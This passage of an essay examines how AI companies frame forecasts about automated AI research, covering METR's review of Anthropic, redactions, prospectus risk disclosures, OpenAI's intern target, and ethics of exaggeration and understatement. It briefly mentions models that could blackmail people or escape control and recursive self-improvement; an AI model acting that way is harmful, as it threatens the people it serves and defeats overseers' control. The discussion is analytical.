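METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but METR thought it "plausible" that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't carry out the assessment, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, she said the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the threshold counts only speedup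 caused by AI, METR's central public figures fall slightly short of it. Cotra's conclusion then requires total acceleration of at least 2x if AI caused all of it, or 2.25x if AI caused 80%. Both are within METR's interval, and METR's staff had seen evidence that the public had not.

### The redactions and McCandlish's reply

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's conclusions. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public now has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

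Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on X the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post in full. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic had withheld what was driving the speedup because the information was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

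This is a good reason for withholding technical details. If Anthropic has found a more efficient way to train models, publishing it would help competitors, including careless ones. The argument is much weaker as a defence of the August report. A rival learns very little from the sentence "we may already be progressing twice as fast", because it doesn't explain how. At most, it might make competitors try harder, but Amodei's September essay could have done the same.

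McCandlish's reply didn't mention the finding that the August report had understated the acceleration. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. If the analysis includes a central estimate, a range and the share of the speedup that Anthropic attributes to AI, outsiders will be able to compare it directly with METR's figures. It would also help if Anthropic explained why it changed the wording of its August estimate for the public.

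METR based its assessment on information it described as relatively narrow, and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data. METR considered the two employees it worked with most closely to be the company's leading experts on the subject, but they also chose much of what it saw. Its understanding of what might hold back further progress changed several times as it learned new details, which suggests that more data could have changed it again. It found no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

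Mowshowitz wants more of the evidence published and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. Lawmakers could then read the redacted passages without the company revealing them to its competitors.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October Anthropic released a draft prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. In June, Favaro and Clark had said that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable and that the world should be able to slow it down.

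These positions are consistent. The company had also said in June that stopping alone would mostly change who was in front, and Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus makes slowing down conditional on the rest of the industry slowing too. But a legislator who read the June statement would mainly learn that self-improving AI was a danger to prepare for, while an investor who read the prospectus would mainly learn that the company had to develop it to stay competitive.

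Mowshowitz also thought that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his reading, it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Some Anthropic employees have written very differently from the company's prospectus, as Mowshowitz describes it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment work, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He considered current models fairly well aligned, but thought the difficult part would come with systems that people could no longer easily supervise, and he did not think anyone had solved it.

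However, the risk factors in a prospectus are meant to warn investors about what could reduce the value of their shares, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would affect all investments equally. Mowshowitz makes a similar point himself when he jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. The company's lawyers also had reason to be careful, because the legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering.

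The company also disclosed the danger. Anissa Gardizy of the *Wall Street Journal*, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described a "sprawling list of risk factors" that included uncertainty over how Anthropic would prevent its models from causing harm, sophisticated cyberattacks and possible blackmail by uncontrolled models. Mowshowitz thinks self-improving AI would probably kill everyone, so almost any prospectus would seem complacent to him. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might think a brief mention was about right.

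Anthropic's statements elsewhere are a better comparison. Amodei has written a long essay about how AI could go catastrophically wrong, and he has asked the whole industry to slow down because of that danger. If he believes what he wrote, a document meant to raise money for the company's next models should have stated the danger more directly. Loss of control is also a commercial risk well before it is a risk to everyone, because a single serious accident could lead a government to shut the business down. Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore fair even if extinction is much less likely than he thinks.

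### Meta and Google DeepMind

Other companies have published much less material that outsiders could compare with their statements. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter about what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, that the improvement was slow for now but undeniable, and that superintelligence was "now in sight".

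Yann LeCun, still Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had argued for years that the large language models behind today's chatbots would not lead to human-level intelligence, however much companies scaled them up. Zuckerberg's letter therefore did not summarize what Meta's leading scientists thought. But Zuckerberg had just set up a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence and put other people in charge of it, so LeCun's doubts don't show that the letter misrepresented the views of the people doing the work.

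At Google DeepMind, the difference is one of tone. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis said that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, which is one of the most dramatic words available. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's work on AI for science, had sounded more down to earth a year earlier, when he told a journalist that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to find better algorithms, was a sort of "super coding agent".

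AlphaEvolve had improved the process that produced it. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's main family of models, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is recursive self-improvement in the weak sense of the term, and another executive might well have announced it as such. Kohli told listeners what the system did, while Hassabis told them where he thought such systems would lead. The two men may have the same expectations. Kohli was presenting one product, and AI improved a good deal in the year between the two remarks.

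### The range of opinion among researchers

The most useful evidence about what individual researchers think comes from interviews that Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger conducted with 25 of them in August and September 2025. The researchers came from universities and from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so companies' publicity departments did not invent this concern.

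The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and would gradually turn from an assistant into a developer. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that were best at research for their own use. A year later, METR found that Anthropic's staff were working with models that the public didn't have.

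The interviews covered 25 people, who were not chosen at random, so the numbers can't be taken as percentages of the whole field. Too few people came from each company to tell whether a particular company's forecast matches its staff's. The interviews do make it unlikely that any official date for self-improving AI represents a consensus.

Company researchers may expect faster progress than academics do because they know more. They use better models and see results before anyone else. Alternatively, they may have joined a company because they were already optimistic, or their shares and colleagues may have influenced them. METR's assessment is some evidence for the first explanation. Its staff had no shares in Anthropic and did not expect a marked acceleration, but most of those on the project came to believe in one after seeing the company's data.

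None of this reveals what anyone privately believes. Clark chose to publish his odds, and Anthropic's employees voted where their colleagues could see them. The company gave even the private version of the August report to outside evaluators, and several people with different opinions may have worked on it. That version proves that someone at Anthropic was willing to write that the speedup might exceed two, but not that Amodei or any other particular person thought so when the public version came out.

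Differences between statements are also weak evidence of insincerity. If Clark puts the chance of an event at 60%, he can stress that figure to legislators and the 40% chance that it won't happen to a nervous customer, and believe everything he says. To show that he was insincere, someone would need to find two different probabilities he gave for the same event at about the same time. The closest Anthropic has come to this is the August report, where it told METR of a doubt about its own estimate that it did not share with the public.

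## Forecasts stated in order to change what happens

Comparing a forecast with the evidence works best when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Predicting rain doesn't make it more likely, but predicting that AI will soon improve itself may draw money and engineers into making that happen, or frighten governments into preventing it.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the best-known case in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because of a false rumour that it can't pay its depositors. The depositors believe the rumour and rush to withdraw their savings, and it comes true because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

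Merton also recognised the reverse, what he called a suicidal prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. In an earlier paper he suggested that Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which slowed or even prevented that misery.

Suppose a laboratory expects automated research in ten years if it says nothing. Suppose also that publishing an earlier date attracts more investment, so the technology arrives 4 + T/2 years after the laboratory publishes a forecast of T years. If the laboratory publishes its private estimate of ten years, the technology arrives in nine, and the forecast is wrong only because it was published. A forecast of two years halves the wait to five years but is wrong by three. Only a forecast of eight years comes true. Herbert Simon proved in 1954, for election polls, that a forecaster can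 always find a figure that is still correct after people react to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the reaction.

This makes it harder to say whether the head of the laboratory believes her forecast. She could honestly say ten years if nobody else would hear it, and eight years if everyone would.

Merton's bank is harder still, because two opposite forecasts would each come true. The bank fails if a trusted official announces that it is about to fail, and survives if she announces that it is safe. She can't choose between the announcements on accuracy, so she has to ask which outcome would be better. AI forecasts are only partly like this. A widely believed forecast of rapid progress could attract funding that helps bring it about, but funding can't make an unworkable method work.

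A warning that succeeds can look the same as a false alarm. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few systems failed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the engineers had exaggerated. Countries that had done little to prepare also had few serious failures, which is some evidence of exaggeration, although many of those countries relied less on old computers.

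A speaker can make her warning conditional so that it won't turn out false if people heed it. She might say, "If companies go on at this pace, I think there's a 20% chance that we lose control of AI within ten years." If companies then slow down, as Amodei has asked them to, later events will neither contradict nor confirm her claim, so listeners have to judge it by her reasons.

She also can't be sure which way her warning will push people. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Shortly after Vice President J.D. Vance read "AI 2027", an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was intent on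 a race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem. If his friends were right, "AI 2027" could help cause a race even though it was meant partly as a warning about one.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have studied this process in other technologies, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers say that a technology could do something valuable. If companies and funders accept this, they set aside money, hire people and write the promise into their plans. The researchers then have to deliver what they had said was only possible, and rivals join in for fear of being left behind. Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues reviewed this research in 2006 and concluded that expectations guide research, give it legitimacy and attract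 investment, as well as describing the future.

Moore's law is a standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The chip industry later built the trend into shared roadmaps that told suppliers what to have ready and when. A forecast like this can shape an industry even if many of the people acting on it don't believe it, because a manufacturer who privately doubts the trend still has to keep up with it if he thinks his competitors will.

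### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has tried to use a promise in this way. In October 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman presented these as internal goals and warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had made the automated researcher its "North Star" and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) to build it. This looks like van Lente's requirement, though the decision to build the researcher may have come first and caused both the announcement and the reorganisation.

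In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher's use of agents came to more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

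The agents still needed a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge their results on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks. This figure excludes failures, so if the agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output.

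None of this contradicts the announcement, because OpenAI defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and human interns need help too. But the definition also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which are longer than the tasks this figure covers. In March, Heaven had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern, which suggests much less supervision. OpenAI set the target, defined success and did the measuring. To its credit, it also published the figure for interventions and cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of activity.

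### A target reported as a prediction

OpenAI's dates are targets, but several journalists reported them as predictions. If the company has no automated researcher by March 2028, it will have missed a target, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong about anything.

The Information wrote about a "very specific prediction" from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and eWeek wrote that Altman had been "predicting" both the intern and the researcher. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reported that the intern had arrived ahead of a researcher "operational by March 2028", as if that were settled. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* kept the original meaning by saying the company "hopes" to have the researcher by then.

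Journalists have some excuse for treating a target as a forecast, since announcing a target implies that the speaker thinks it is achievable. Announcing one she thought was hopeless would be dishonest. But a manager may reasonably pick a date she has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date makes people work faster. If readers take that date for her median, they will expect the technology too soon. They may also credit the company with having "predicted" the intern correctly and trust the 2028 date more. Meeting the first target is some evidence that the company will meet the second, but weaker evidence than if somebody else had decided what counted as an intern.

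### The argument that hype steers investment and policy

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, with promises set so far in an undefined future that almost nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype excites people briefly and then often disappoints them, but deep hype lasts because nobody can say when the promise has failed.

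He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four are about AGI itself: what the term means, what AGI would be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. A vague promise also appeals to more people, because the same term can lead an investor to hope for profits, a general to worry about China and a doctor to imagine cures.

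As evidence that such talk affects investment, he points to Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology start-up. As evidence that it affects policy, he cites President Trump's support for Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and the US Senate's May 2023 hearing on AI, at which Altman testified.

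These examples show that grand promises, money and political attention coincided, but not that the promises brought the money and attention. Investors could also see that ChatGPT was one of the fastest-growing products ever, and Belsunces Gonçalves himself says its success made the larger vision more believable. He calls his paper theoretical and doesn't test the causal claim, for instance by comparing companies that made grand promises with similar ones that didn't. He also wrongly places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after the Senate hearing. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, and the hearing was on 16 May.

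His definition fits talk of colonising the galaxy better than it fits OpenAI's targets, which have dates anyone can look up. It also counts warnings as hype. He argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems and lets technology leaders pose as ethical guardians of AI's future. Such talk may well have these effects, but that doesn't show that the danger is unreal, and he mostly assumes that AGI isn't feasible.

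### The case for speaking for effect

If a forecast can change what happens, a speaker may think that she should choose the version that does the most good. Her argument needs four premises:

- The public's decision matters a great deal, and people will pay attention only to a short, simple message.
- A selective message will lead to better beliefs or decisions than a fully candid one.
- The speaker knows which decisions would be better.
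- Experts owe the public good results and have no separate duty to be sincere or open.

Many people attribute this argument to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. In 1989 he told *Discover* magazine that scientists must tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have." He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

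Critics usually leave out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon also attributed to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* confirms that Schneider never said them. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about a style of journalism that gives nobody time for caveats, and that he rejected the idea that the end justifies the means. So he accepted the premise that attention is short, but not the premise that there is no duty to be honest.

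Even in the full quotation, Schneider says that scientists "have to" make little mention of their doubts, and a reader could fairly take that as advice. His practical suggestions are better. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a series of articles and books in increasing detail, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. He also urged scientists to say which probabilities were subjective and to explain that what society should do is a question of values. A forecaster can follow this advice in a few sentences, but it helps only the people who look further, as with caveats in a footnote.

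Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He thinks what matters is whether the public ends up with true beliefs. Using the example of climate science, he argues that many people have an idealised picture of how scientists work, so if they see the ordinary arguments and compromises behind a sound result, they may wrongly stop trusting it.

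John reasonably argues that a scientist who personally doubts a well-established result should usually still report it as established, because the public needs to know what the evidence supports more than what she thinks. But this works because the scientific community has demanding standards for accepting results, and AI companies have no comparable standards for forecasts. When the head of an AI laboratory names a year, listeners may have little to go on besides her own judgment, so it matters much more whether she is giving it honestly.

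### Lost trust and the right to decide

One objection is that selective messages stop working when people find out about them. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect officials are withholding information "for their own good", and that people then disengage because they weren't shown the reasoning. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* (2021) also rejects John's position on grounds of trust.

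Candour may not always increase trust. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so scientists who want the most trust may have to lie. It proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news doesn't shock them. This seems right, because trust is useful to listeners only when the speaker deserves it, and a company that raised trust by hiding its mistakes would leave its listeners worse off.

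The political theorist Alfred Moore (2018) criticizes the assumption that experts know what is good for people. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of doctors said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. When researchers repeated the survey in 1977, 97% of doctors preferred to tell patients. Moore says that people often discuss the public's distrust of experts but should worry at least as much about experts' distrust of the public.

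The doctors could have been wrong to keep quiet even if their patients had been happier not knowing. A patient with a year to live may want to make peace with her brother or refuse treatment, and her doctor can't make those choices for her. Legislators and voters similarly have to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and a forecaster's technical knowledge doesn't entitle her to decide for them. The doctors at least had little to gain from silence, whereas an AI company can gain or lose a great deal from what the public decides.

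Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John's case looks weak once one considers the journalists who report science. If a speaker leaves out her doubts because she thinks the public can't handle them, journalists can't report those doubts, even to readers who could handle them.

### Understatement for effect

People who are very worried about AI sometimes understate their views for effect. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) criticises them for this. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, had met many people who privately thought it best to stop progress towards AGI but considered this infeasible. To be taken seriously, these people publicly supported milder measures and kept quiet about their full view, while avoiding outright lies.

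Leahy and Alfour call this lying because, in their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie whatever the intention. They also say it harmed people who spoke openly. So many worried people supported companies' voluntary safety policies more loudly than a halt that the two men often heard they were in a minority. Each person who kept quiet to seem reasonable made the next person who spoke up seem less reasonable, so the belief that a halt was politically hopeless could be self-fulfilling.

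One reader of Leahy and Alfour replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that this isn't what "lying" means, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20. This is a good reply about campaigning, but it doesn't defend people who hide what they would prefer.

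Others denied that the people accused held the hidden belief. Leahy and Alfour had accused the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano of a loud silence. He answered that he had never hidden his views about the dangers of AI and had often said that building it later and more slowly would reduce the risk. Greenblatt doubted that the people they criticised believed what the essay attributed to them, since many thought that measures short of a halt could bring the risk of catastrophe below 10%. But he agreed that avoiding true statements in order to stay respectable and gain power was "sketchy". Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, argued that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without very strong evidence, because such accusations make discussion almost impossible. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had moved to Washington agreed that hidden beliefs make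 honesty harder for others, but thought the accusations of lying and cowardice were wrong.

Soares argues on more practical grounds that understatement doesn't work. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about recursive self-improvement leading to a superintelligence that wiped everyone out, and that it could start in as little as three years.

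Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to talk much more explicitly about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill should have been even milder. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect big companies, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He acknowledges that the veto fits both explanations.

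He had better evidence from asking people to endorse a book about extinction from AI that he had written with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and people who agree to read a book about extinction are probably more open to the idea than average. The friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 was impressed but pointed out that bluntness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

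In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader doubted that a stronger bill would have won over any of its opponents. Soares recalled thinking that his version of the bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate. Another participant said that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't simply say that AI development is ridiculous and should stop. He thought a movement to stop it could make many possible futures much worse, as happened when Iranian leftists demanded the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it, so for him a qualified statement is the candid one. Soares would presumably not object, since a footnote in the post defines courage as plainly naming what you think the real problem is, which can be done politely.

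The same standard should apply to exaggeration and understatement. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed that anyone who thinks a deception is justified should ask whether she could defend it openly to reasonable people, including those she means to deceive. A campaigner can openly say, "I'd rather stop altogether, but I support this bill." But if she thinks AI will probably kill us and calls the risk unlikely so that people will listen, she can't tell them this and still expect the understatement to win them over. An executive who names his earliest plausible date to impress investors couldn't tell them his reason either.

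It can be hard to tell exaggeration from understatement, as with Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023. Belsunces Gonçalves counts it as part of the hype because Altman warned about AGI, while a commenter replying to Leahy and Alfour criticised it for saying too little. A senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. When Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said only that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Anyone who thinks he was exaggerating the danger to promote his company has to explain why he avoided repeating his most dramatic statement about it.

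### Warnings that also attract investors

Warning that an AI system might soon outthink its makers also implies that the system is extraordinarily capable, which appeals to investors, whereas warnings about most products deter buyers. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic warn about self-improving AI while working to build it.

A warning can benefit the person who gives it without being an advertisement. A doctor who owns shares in a vaccine maker and sees the first cases of a dangerous epidemic should warn people and tell them about the shares, even though the warning will make her richer. Soares's essay is partly an advertisement in the ordinary sense, since it asks readers to preorder his book. But he says so, and buying the book doesn't add to the danger it describes, whereas investing in an AI company may.

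The moral difference depends on whether the speaker chooses her words for their effect on investors. If the doctor describes the epidemic as she would have without the shares, she has given a warning that happens to make money. If she makes it sound worse to raise the share price, she is advertising, and in one way behaving worse than an ordinary advertiser. People discount advertisements because they know they are being sold something, but they are less skeptical of a warning because they assume the person giving it wants to protect them.

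Outsiders can't tell which of these an AI executive is doing, but they can look at what he does when the warning and the investment conflict. An executive who means his warning mainly as a warning should be willing to state it as plainly to shareholders as to legislators, and to support rules that would cost his company money. He should also correct investors who hear about the danger and conclude only that the technology must be impressive.
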